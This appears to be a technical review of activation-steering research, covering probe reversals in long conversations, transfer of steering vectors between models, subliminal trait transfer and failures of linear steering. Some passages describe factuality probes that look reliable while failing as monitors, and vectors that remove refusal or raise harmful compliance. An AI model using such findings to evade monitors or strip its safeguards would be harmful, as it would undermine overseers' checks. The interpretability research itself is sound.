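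Steering does not seem to resist drift better than instructions do. In the study of occupational roles, steered models lost their role over 30 turns at about the same rate as prompted ones. The comparison used only 18 conversations, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Opposite day

Conversations can also change what a direction appears to represent. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for factuality and ethics in Gemma-3-27B and tracked them from turn to turn.

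They started with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, balanced so that "Yes" was correct about half the time. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activation at the answer token and trained a logistic probe on 90% of the questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Because they supplied both answers, they could score answers that the model would never have chosen.

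They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the incorrect one. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe mostly ranks incorrect answers above correct ones.

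In the simplest test, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answers. The model agrees, and then two sample questions are given reversed answers. Before the announcement, the probe separated correct and incorrect answers cleanly. Afterwards, the margin between them shrank, and by the end of the samples it was negative. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way to questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern for both directions in Qwen3-14B, though with more noise.

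The model had not necessarily changed how it represented facts or ethics. In ordinary conversation, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on ordinary conversation cannot distinguish the two. On opposite day, the model should give the false answer, and the probe follows that answer instead of the true one. Karlekar and colleagues describe this kind of spurious correlation.

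Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by the facts in both cases. This required a direction that separated true from false even when the expected answers were reversed. They used the new probe in their remaining experiments on factuality but did not test a corrected ethics direction in the same way, so their evidence about ethics comes only from a probe that may have tracked the expected answer.

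### Role-play reverses some answers and leaves others alone

The corrected probe still failed in some conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts as if Gemma had written the model's side. In one, taken from earlier published research, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. At various turns, they added test questions and measured the margin.

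For general questions about science, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The researchers counted denials of consciousness as the factual answers, which some people would dispute, and they included the chakra script partly because its answers are less ambiguous. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar pattern. These are the shares that matched the researchers' labels:

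| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness script | After chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A monitor that checked the probe only on general facts would therefore look reliable while failing on the conversation's topic. The researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well it handled general questions in these conversations, which accounts for some of its stability on those questions. But the gap between general and topical questions appeared at every layer from the point where the probe became reliable.

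The topical questions reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as similar as they could, so the reversal did not depend on another author's script.

Fiction had much less effect. When a user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one, the margin for questions about the story's subject barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the role-play did. False claims in the text therefore can't alone explain the reversals.

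The effect was strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter model. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest model may be worse at following one. The results from Qwen3-14B could not show which explanation is right, because it answered the consciousness questions at chance even with no conversation.

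Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction along which "Yes" and "No" are opposites, had the same problem. Its directions usually worked without a prior conversation, but after a long one they often did worse than chance, sometimes even on general facts.

### A change of role or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Their best evidence is a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, the margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth with the speaker, so a change in belief could explain the result only if the belief reversed every turn.

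In another test, they extended the chakra conversation by one exchange. The user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the scripted reply criticises them. The margin for the chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. This fast recovery fits a change of role from mystic to critic. The similar results for scripted and live conversations also fit an explanation based on roles, since a script can assign the model a role without the model writing any of the words.

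The evidence doesn't exclude a change of belief, though. If a model's "belief" is whatever it treats as true given the text so far, it could change in a single turn, and a script could change it as easily as a live conversation could. The incomplete recovery may also reflect some lasting influence. A more direct test would give the model a task that requires the true fact while it is still in the role. If it used the fact correctly, that would support the role-play explanation.

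A reversal in a factuality probe is an error because facts do not depend on the speaker. Preferences do, so the change of sign in Gemma's preference readout under the evil persona is not an error. A reversal in an ethics direction would be an error if the direction should identify wrong conduct, but not if it should identify conduct that the current character approves of.

### When the same push has the opposite effect

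A direction's readout can change without changing its steering effect. For example, Gemma's preference vector steered the evil persona well even though its readout transferred poorly. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested steering separately. They fitted a direction to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes", using the token just before the answer, where the direction could still influence what the model said. The training data again included opposite-day prompts.

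Steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about both topics when there was no prior conversation, and it had a similar effect after the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to answer "No".

The researchers conclude that changes in representation can reverse the effect of an intervention. The direction may instead have kept its meaning while the model used it differently. After the chakra script, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly. If it was computing the true answer and then giving the opposite, steering it towards "the correct answer is Yes" would make it answer "No". A formal model of how steering can change sign gives a more general explanation. In either case, a developer who had tested the vector only in short prompts would have had no warning that its effect could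 reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a few concepts, and only a few conversations because each conversation needed its own set of questions. Asking a test question may itself change the role the model is playing. Their probes read the activation at the answer token, but they steered at the token before it. The steering results therefore do not establish whether the factuality directions from the earlier experiments influence what the model says.

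## Moving a direction between models and between sizes

A steering vector that works under new prompts is still tied to the model it came from. Translating it into a second model is a stronger test of generalisation than extracting a new vector there. If the translation works, a developer could also find a vector in a small, cheap model and use it in a large one.

### Fitting a map

One model's vector often can't be added to another model's activations because the activations have different sizes. Each activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B use the same number, so Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, could copy vectors directly from one to the other. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, with two-choice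 questions. For six of the seven, the copied vectors brought Llama 2's probability of giving the target answer to between 45% and 56%, close to chance, whether it had started at 30% or 81%. The vectors were supposed to raise that probability.

To translate a vector properly, researchers fit a map, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Using both models' activations on the same texts, they choose the matrix M and the constant p that minimise

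Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ + p − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations on text i. A map with a constant is called affine, and one without it is linear.

The map between two models should include its constant when applied to activations, but not when applied to steering vectors. Suppose again that the positive and negative examples in the first model average (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the steering vector is (2, 1). Suppose also that an activation (x, y) in the first model maps to (2y + 5, −x + 5) in the second. The two averages become (9, 2) and (7, 4), and the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a steering vector of (2, −2). Mapping the original steering vector with the constant included would instead give (7, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.37 with the correct vector.

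### Harm, happiness and fairness across families

Huang and colleagues mapped vectors from each of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to the other two. Besides the seven behaviours, they tested harm, happiness, fear and fairness. They used a classifier to count harmful outputs and GPT-4o mini to rate happiness and fear from 0 to 10. They measured fairness by how often the text contained gendered terms such as "women" and "female", and treated fewer such terms as fairer.

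The researchers first fitted each map on the same texts that they had used to extract the vector. They then repeated the test with maps fitted on texts about a different concept. These are averages over the three models:

| Concept | No steering | Model's own vector | Mapped vector, map fitted on same concept | Mapped vector, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (harmful outputs) | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
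| Happiness (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear (0–10) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Fairness (gendered terms, lower is fairer) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

When the map was fitted on the same concept's texts, the mapped vectors worked about as well as the second model's own. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. A steering vector is a weighted sum of activations, and a linear map turns it into the same weighted sum of mapped activations. So if the map fits the second model's activations perfectly on those texts, it must turn the first model's difference in means into the second's. A perfect fit is easy to get when there are fewer texts than dimensions in an activation.

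For the four concepts in the table, the vector was the direction along which the differences between paired texts varied most, so the match may not be exact. But the mapped vector would still be a combination of the second model's own differences.

The maps fitted on another concept give a better test. On average, the mapped vectors kept about half of the effect for harm, two-fifths for happiness and a seventh for fear. The results varied widely between pairs of models. With Llama 2 as the target, a harm vector from Qwen2 made 94% of outputs harmful, while one from Llama 3.1 made 36% harmful. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on neutral text, generally kept more of the effect, 44–93% for truthfulness and sentiment.

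Fairness seems to transfer best, but its measure is crude, and Qwen2's own vector slightly increased the use of gendered terms. The harm result is narrower than its name suggests, because a harmful output shows only that the model complied with a request. Models can represent harm and refusal separately, so the mapped vector may have changed compliance without changing which requests the target model represented as harmful.

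Huang and colleagues also mapped a harm vector from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. In the small model, the vector made at most 54% of outputs harmful at any strength. In the larger model, the mapped vector made up to 88% harmful, the same as the larger model's own vector. They call this weak-to-strong transfer. However, they fitted this map on the concept's own texts, so it may largely have rebuilt the larger model's vector from the larger model's activations.

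### From small models to large ones in the same family

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, which should make it easier to map a direction from one to another. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects the activations of any two such models. They suggest that each model stores a different projection of a universal set of features, and that the map undoes one model's projection and applies the other's.

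The maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were fitted on general text, in some cases mixed with chat logs, so no map depended on the examples behind a particular steering vector. A vector for removing refusal, mapped in either direction, worked about as well as the target model's own vector. The results are averages over only 15 samples at each steering strength.

When Bello and colleagues mapped steering vectors, they included the map's constant term, which adds the same shift to every vector. The refusal result suggests that the shift did little damage in that case. Steering with a random vector sent through the same map would show how much of the effect came from the shift.

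They also ran the multiple-choice tests from Tan and colleagues. Across questions, Gemma-2-9B's preference for the target answer under the mapped vector correlated strongly with its preference under its own vector. But weak steering would also give a high correlation, even if the mapped vector shifted the preference the wrong way, because at zero strength the two runs are identical and the correlation is exactly 1.

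Their direct evidence for universal features is doubtful. They took two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, and used a linear map to predict the 2B model's 16,384 feature vectors from those of the 9B model. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far below the error for random matrices, which they interpret as strong support. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common for these autoencoders, the full set has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs would then leave an error of about

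128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

even if the two sets were unrelated. Separately trained autoencoders also have no reason to number their features in the same order. The steering results do not depend on this comparison, but they need support from elsewhere, since Bello and colleagues cite a concurrent study that had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to those of another model in the same family, using 100,000 tokens and no activations. A language model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary and scores possible next tokens by comparing these vectors with its final activation. A steering vector added in the middle of a model partly persists to the end, where it favours the tokens whose unembedding vectors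 it resembles. If the map preserves those resemblances, the mapped vector should favour the same tokens.

Tests of mapping a steering vector from one model to another used Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and four sizes of GPT-2. The Llama behaviours included corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), survival instinct and a preference for small immediate rewards. The GPT-2 tests involved subtracting a toxicity vector. In most cases, the mapped vector had a similar effect to the target model's own vector. When the vector for immediate rewards was mapped from the 8B model to the 3B model, it was closest to words such as "simpler" and "immediate".

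A map built this way matches the words that a vector promotes at the end of the model, so it may not preserve a direction that works through later computation, as Gemma's preference vector seems to. Transfer also doesn't require similar word geometry. Lee and colleagues found much less similarity between sizes of Gemma 2, yet Bello and colleagues' activation maps worked in that family.

### A mapped direction at 235 billion parameters

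Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, transferred a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to related models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a reasoning model less likely to stop and question its own work. To build it, Vitenko took activations from 35 points in one mathematics solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait". A companion model described each activation in words, including what the model would probably write next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution continued. A second companion model converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and the direction is the average difference between the two sets.

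Vitenko then fitted maps from the small model to each larger one, dropped the constant term when mapping the direction, and added the result at paragraph breaks. Vitenko set the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length and tuned that fraction separately for each model.

| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
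| 1.7B (source) | 100% | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 75% | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 75% | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 150% | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made solutions longer in all three larger models, so the shortening did not come from the maps or the steering strength. Vitenko also built a vector from the difference in means between ordinary points and points just before "Wait". In the 8B model, the mapped version of this vector cut token use by 22.0%, about four-fifths of the 26.7% cut from the model's own version.

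Steering directions transferred between models even though the maps reproduced whole activations poorly. Mapping activations into the small model's space and back preserved 58% of the variation between them for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B model.

Steering Qwen3-8B along the value axis also reduces backtracking, so Vitenko's direction may overlap with that axis. But Vitenko built the direction from what the model was about to write, which does not necessarily depend on how well the solution was going. At one of the 35 points in the source solution, doubt was justified because the model had just calculated an area as 624 when the problem gave it as 288. The loss of accuracy on hard problems would be expected if steering also suppressed useful checks, though Vitenko's tests do not rule out other causes.

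The experiments across model families, by Huang and colleagues and by Sadeghi and Becker, covered the most clearly evaluative concepts, such as happiness and sentiment. The three studies within families mostly mapped directions for refusal, dispositions or reasoning style. None of the five mapped a preference vector, a value axis or a functional welfare axis, so it is unknown whether those directions correspond between models.

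### Reuse between related models

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may not need a map, because they start with the same coordinates. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer to improve a model's mathematics. They then added one model's vectors directly to related models. In the results below, 1 is the gain a model gets from its own vectors, 0 is no gain, and a negative number means the vectors made the model worse.

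| Transfer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to mathematics | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruction-tuned to mathematics | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Mathematics to instruction-tuned | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

In all three families, vectors transferred better from the base model to the instruction-tuned model than the other way around. Transfer was least reliable between two models that had received different further training. A shared origin therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector will transfer.

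Some of the transferred gain may come from word preferences. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Related models share a vocabulary, so such a preference would transfer easily between them.

These vectors were for mathematical reasoning, but evaluative vectors can also lose their effect when moved between related models. The valence vector from the final OLMo-2-32B lost its effect when applied to the base version.

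### Why a liking for cats does not spread between families

Fine-tuning can also pass a trait between models without anyone copying a vector. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a trait produces data that seems unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires it. For example, researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it write lists of numbers. They remove any reference to cats and fine-tune the student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often. This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

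In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts largely like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers used to train the student, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they steered a teacher with the vector instead of instructing it, the student still acquired the trait.

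They then tested why the effect is specific to one model, using Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which come from different developers and did not share pretraining. They extracted vectors in each model for ten traits, four of them a fondness for an animal and six of them emotions. They steered each model with its own vector and measured whether this helped it predict text that the other model had written with the same trait. If L₀ is the prediction error without steering and L₁ the error with it, the measure is

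(L₀ − L₁) / L₀

Steering reliably improved a model's predictions of its own text. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and made no difference to its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. Between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering helped in every test.

Blank and colleagues explain that adding a vector has effects related to its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and side effects specific to the model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Number lists preserve only the side effects, so a model with different side effects can't learn the vector from them. The result for ordinary text fits this explanation less well, because a fondness for cats should be recognisable in such text. Differences in writing style could hide it, though.

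The experiment compared two model families at the same size, so it doesn't test transfer between sizes. It also never moved a vector from one model to the other. A fitted map could still work between Qwen and OLMo, because it aligns the activations directly and doesn't require the side effects to match.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

Steering may also weaken as models grow, even with a vector extracted from the model itself. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using vectors from contrasting pairs. The effect shrank with size, and Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

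y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak change in the probability of the target behaviour and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Almost all of the decline is between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can also fit almost any three declining points, so the good fit is no evidence that steering follows this law at other sizes.

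Two other studies support this. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that Llama 70B was more robust to perturbation than Llama 8B. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that models with more than 7 billion parameters increasingly gave empty answers, such as "I have no comments", when steered for truthfulness. But steering improved truthfulness at every size from 7 to 65 billion parameters when the prompt included a few worked examples, so the problem was partly due to the prompt.

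Other results suggest that steering does not generally weaken as models grow. In Huang and colleagues' tests, steering Qwen2-0.5B with its own vector produced harmful outputs at most 54% of the time, compared with 88% for Qwen2-7B. Vitenko's mapped direction saved about as many tokens at 235 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion, although the largest model needed the strongest steering.

Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Ali and colleagues steered one layer at a time. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, steer by simply adding a vector at every layer. To find each vector, they train a nonlinear predictor of the concept on that layer's activations and take the direction along which the predictor's output changes most.

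How researchers extract the vector can matter as much as where they add it. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts, including moods, fears and personas, in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activations at one of the last four tokens of the prompt, which belong to the chat template and are the same in every prompt. They could steer towards 10% of fears and 99% of moods using one of these tokens, and 75% of fears and 73% of moods using another.

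They then chose a token for each layer based on how strongly it attended to the instruction that evoked the concept. This raised overall success from 49% to 78%, and the full method, which also chose the layers automatically, reached about 95%. They also report large improvements in models of up to 70 billion parameters. A concept that seems impossible to steer in a large model may therefore be steerable with a different token or layer.

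The studies also measure different things. Ali and colleagues measured how far steering moves a probability, which depends on the starting probability. In Huang and colleagues' test, unsteered Qwen2-7B gave the refusing answer 92% of the time, so no vector could have added more than 8 percentage points. Davarmanesh and colleagues counted the concepts for which steering produced a suitable response, and Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each model. A larger model could need stronger steering than a smaller one and still be just as steerable at that higher strength.

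### Which evaluative directions have worked in which models

The table below covers five ways of finding an evaluative direction. A hit means steering changed the intended behaviour, and a dash means the main studies of that method report no steering or readout result for that model.

| Model | Preference vector | Value axis | Functional welfare axis | Hidden valence test | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
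| Gemma-3-27B | hit | – | – | unreliable | – |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | miss (small pilot) | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | hit | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | hit | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | opposed vectors only | hit | – |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | – | mixed | weak |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | – | hit |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | – | – | hit | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B base | – | – | – | – | hit |
| OLMo-2-32B | – | – | – | hit | – |
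| Mistral-Small-24B | – | – | – | hit | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | readout only | – | maze not learned | hit | hit (base model) |
| Nemotron 49B | – | readout only | – | – | – |

Most combinations of model and method are untested, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes a failure. Qwen-3.5-122B, for example, has only one result, a failure in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. The column for the functional welfare axis probably leaves out some results, because Han and colleagues also report effects in other model families.

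Every positive result comes from extracting a new vector for each model, so the table shows where a method works, not where a particular vector does. Two positive results in the same row may also reflect different representations. For example, Llama-3.1-8B responded to both the valence vector and the vectors for human values, but the tests on values used its base version and required it to choose between supplied answers.

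Gemma-3-27B is the clearest case of one model responding differently to two evaluative directions. The preference vector controlled almost all of its choices between tasks, while the valence vector did not reliably affect its later choice between zones. But in the valence experiment, Berg and Kaiser also steered at a later layer and more strongly, and the effect had to last until a later question. Running the zone test on Gemma with the preference vector at layer 23, and then with a valence vector from the same layer, would help show whether the choice of vector or these other differences explain the results.

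## Where straight-line steering breaks down, and why

A steering vector can fail for at least four separate reasons, though researchers often conclude simply that the concept is "nonlinear". The model may encode the concept along a curve, the behaviour may already be close to its limit, the vector's effect may depend on the context, or adding the vector may move activations outside the range that the model normally produces. The last three can happen even if the model encodes the concept along a straight line, so a failed vector is weak evidence about the encoding. Braun lists similar hypotheses and adds that different prompts may need different steering strengths.

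### Curved encoding

Suppose a model places related concepts around a circle with a radius of 1. Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, which cuts across the circle. Halfway between two points that are 90 degrees apart, the activation is cos 45° ≈ 0.71 from the centre. Halfway between opposite points, it is at the centre, equally far from every concept. Adding the full vector reaches the target only from the intended starting point. For example, the vector (−1, 1) moves an activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it moves one at (−1, 0) to (−2, 1), more than twice the radius from the centre.

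Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found loops like this in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays and months, and open curves for letters and ages. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes had more total probability than any single answer. On average, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the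 straight line.

The curve has a built-in advantage in this test because it passes through averages of the model's normal activations. In a second experiment, which provides better evidence, the researchers specified a smooth progression of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths matched the fitted curve better than straight lines did in all four tasks (R² of 0.47–0.78 compared with 0.23–0.42, where 1 is a perfect match).

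Emotions are closer to evaluative concepts than weekdays are. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, emotions form a V in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with neutral near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Human ratings form a similar V, because very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The bend is modest. For most pairs of emotions, the shortest route through neighbouring emotions was 1.0 to 1.8 times the direct distance in Gemma and 0.8 to 1.4 times in Mistral. These distances were based on how easily a classifier could tell two emotions apart. They are rough, since some ratios are below 1 and no route can really be shorter than a straight line. The paper concludes that straight lines approximate the layout well.

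The V-shaped curve is symmetrical, so it alone doesn't easily explain why Llama-3-70B-Instruct stayed coherent when steered towards joy but not towards anger. The researchers also tried a detour, adding one vector towards neutral and another from neutral to the target. This barely changed coherence for anger, which was 2.40 out of 10 with the detour and 2.47 without it. But if both vectors were added at the same layer, later layers received only their sum, which is a single straight-line step, so the detour may never have followed the curve.

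Other explanations are at least as plausible. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry text were swear words, so the vector may have captured swearing more than anger. Safety training may have left the model less able to write coherently when steered towards anger. The researchers also used a single steering strength throughout, and a lower one might have worked for anger.

### When only a nonlinear probe can read a concept

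If a nonlinear probe can read a concept and a linear one can't, that is another possible sign of curved encoding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that the difference in means will miss such a concept. In each of five models, the best linear readability of a concept family at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 across 24 families.

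Arghal, Chen and colleagues report a large gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal through grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares. They then trained probes to predict, from an activation and the coordinates of one square, whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. A small neural network was right 69–75% of the time, and a linear probe was right 20–39% of the time.

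The gap looks like evidence that the model's map is nonlinear, but the linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For each label, it computes

s = w·h + ax + by + c

where h is the activation and (x, y) is the square. Moving the query one square to the right changes the score by a, whatever h is. The probe must therefore favour the same part of the grid in every maze, even if the activation contains the goal's coordinates in plain linear form. A neural network can combine the two inputs, for example by checking whether the square matches those coordinates. A fairer comparison would train a separate linear probe for each square.

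The recovered map was also blurry. The neural network found most goals, but at least 70% of the squares it labelled as the goal were something else. Even a sharp map would show only where the model represents the goal, which is a descriptive property, and not how much the model values reaching it.

### Steering without decoding

Sometimes a vector steers a model even though no probe can find the relevant information. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without worked examples. To check what the unsteered model already represented, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation to show which tokens that activation makes most likely.

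In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, but the lens ranked it among its top ten tokens no more than 10% of the time at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% and the lens reached only 5.6%. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, it did at most slightly better than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. These five seem to contradict the claim in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that no steering method can work when even a nonlinear probe fails.

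Nadaf suggests that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "name the capital", and that the model needs many more layers to follow it. Steering usually worked best at early layers, while answers became readable only near the end. This idea would also explain why the answer is missing from unsteered activations, since the model may not compute it until it receives the instruction.

Differences in scoring may account for some of the gap. Steering counted as successful if the right capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens counted as correct only if it predicted the answer's expected first token as the next token. Even with steering, the lens was correct at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction, so it should have been correct whenever the steered model named the capital immediately. The answer may often have come a few tokens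 later, or begun with a different token from the expected one.

The opposite pattern, in which the lens could read the answer but steering failed, occurred in only three cases. Its rarity doesn't make the failure on Qwen-3.5-122B an anomaly, because Gilg and colleagues read preferences with a trained probe, which can detect information that the lens misses. None of Nadaf's tasks was evaluative in the relevant sense, though rewriting text to reverse its sentiment came closest.

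### Saturation

Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of a choice. If the model would otherwise make that choice 50% of the time, the probability rises to 88%. If it starts at 95%, the probability rises only to 99.3%, an increase about nine times smaller. This is one reason a vector may seem unable to promote something the model already favours, as with Gemma's ordinary tasks. Reporting the change in log-odds avoids this problem. If the effect shrinks in log-odds too, the limit lies earlier in the model's computation.

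In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that in a simplified language model, the probability of a target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. They then tested eleven real models with concepts including evil, joy and depression. The share of outputs that a judge model classified as showing the concept mostly followed the same curve. In some exceptions, strong steering made punctuation the most likely next token, and the text became incoherent.

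As steering gets stronger, the probability of a given word can rise and then fall. Suppose the only possible next words are "fine", "cruel" and "murderous", with logits of 5, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering adds 1 to the logit of "cruel" and 2 to that of "murderous". The probability of "cruel" is 4.7% with no steering, 23.3% at a strength of 2.5 and 4.7% again at a strength of 5, because most of the probability has moved to "murderous". A researcher who tracked only "cruel" could conclude that strong steering had stopped working.

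The same theory gives a reason to prefer weak steering. When the steering strength is near zero, the model's average prediction error grows with the square of that strength. Doubling a small steering strength therefore roughly doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the added error.

### Context gating

A vector can also have a strong effect in every context and none on average. Suppose that

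effect = g(context) × (v·h)

where g is 1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. A push that raises v·h by 2 then adds 2 to the log-odds in half of the cases and subtracts 2 in the rest, so the average change is zero. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a reversal after a conversation about chakras. A vector that does nothing has the same average, but a much smaller spread around it.

A vector can look gated on one measure but not on another. Gemma's preference vector has a large effect on how cruel the replies are under the evil persona and none under the default assistant, but it influences which task the model chooses under both.

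A related problem arises when a concept's direction changes from one context to another. If the directions in two contexts are at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. With 100 contexts whose directions are all at right angles to one another, the similarity falls to 0.1. The averaged vector must then be ten times as long as a single context's own vector to have its full effect in any of them, and a vector that long may garble the text.

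Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this turning for 20 concepts, including apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions and computed the difference in activations for every combination. They call their measure granularity:

granularity = (average cosine within a question) / (average cosine over all pairs)

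If differences have an average cosine of 0.8 when they share a question and 0.75 when they don't, the granularity is about 1.1, and one direction works for all the questions. If the average for different questions is 0.2 instead, the granularity is about 3.9. Concepts with higher granularity reached lower steering scores even after a long search (correlation −0.46), but granularity leaves about four-fifths of the variation in scores unexplained. Some of the difference between questions may come from features of the question that don't affect the behaviour and cancel out in the average.

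A stronger steering vector can be less stable than a weaker one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tested vectors built from different sets of attention heads on English questions, French questions and multiple choice. The set that steered less strongly had more consistent effects across formats.

### Leaving the normal range of activations

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. If the vector is at right angles to the activation and 6% as long, it turns the activation by about 3 degrees and lengthens it by 0.2%. A vector 30% as long turns it by 17 degrees and lengthens it by 4%, and one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%. Since activations differ in length, the same vector turns the activations of some tokens further than others.

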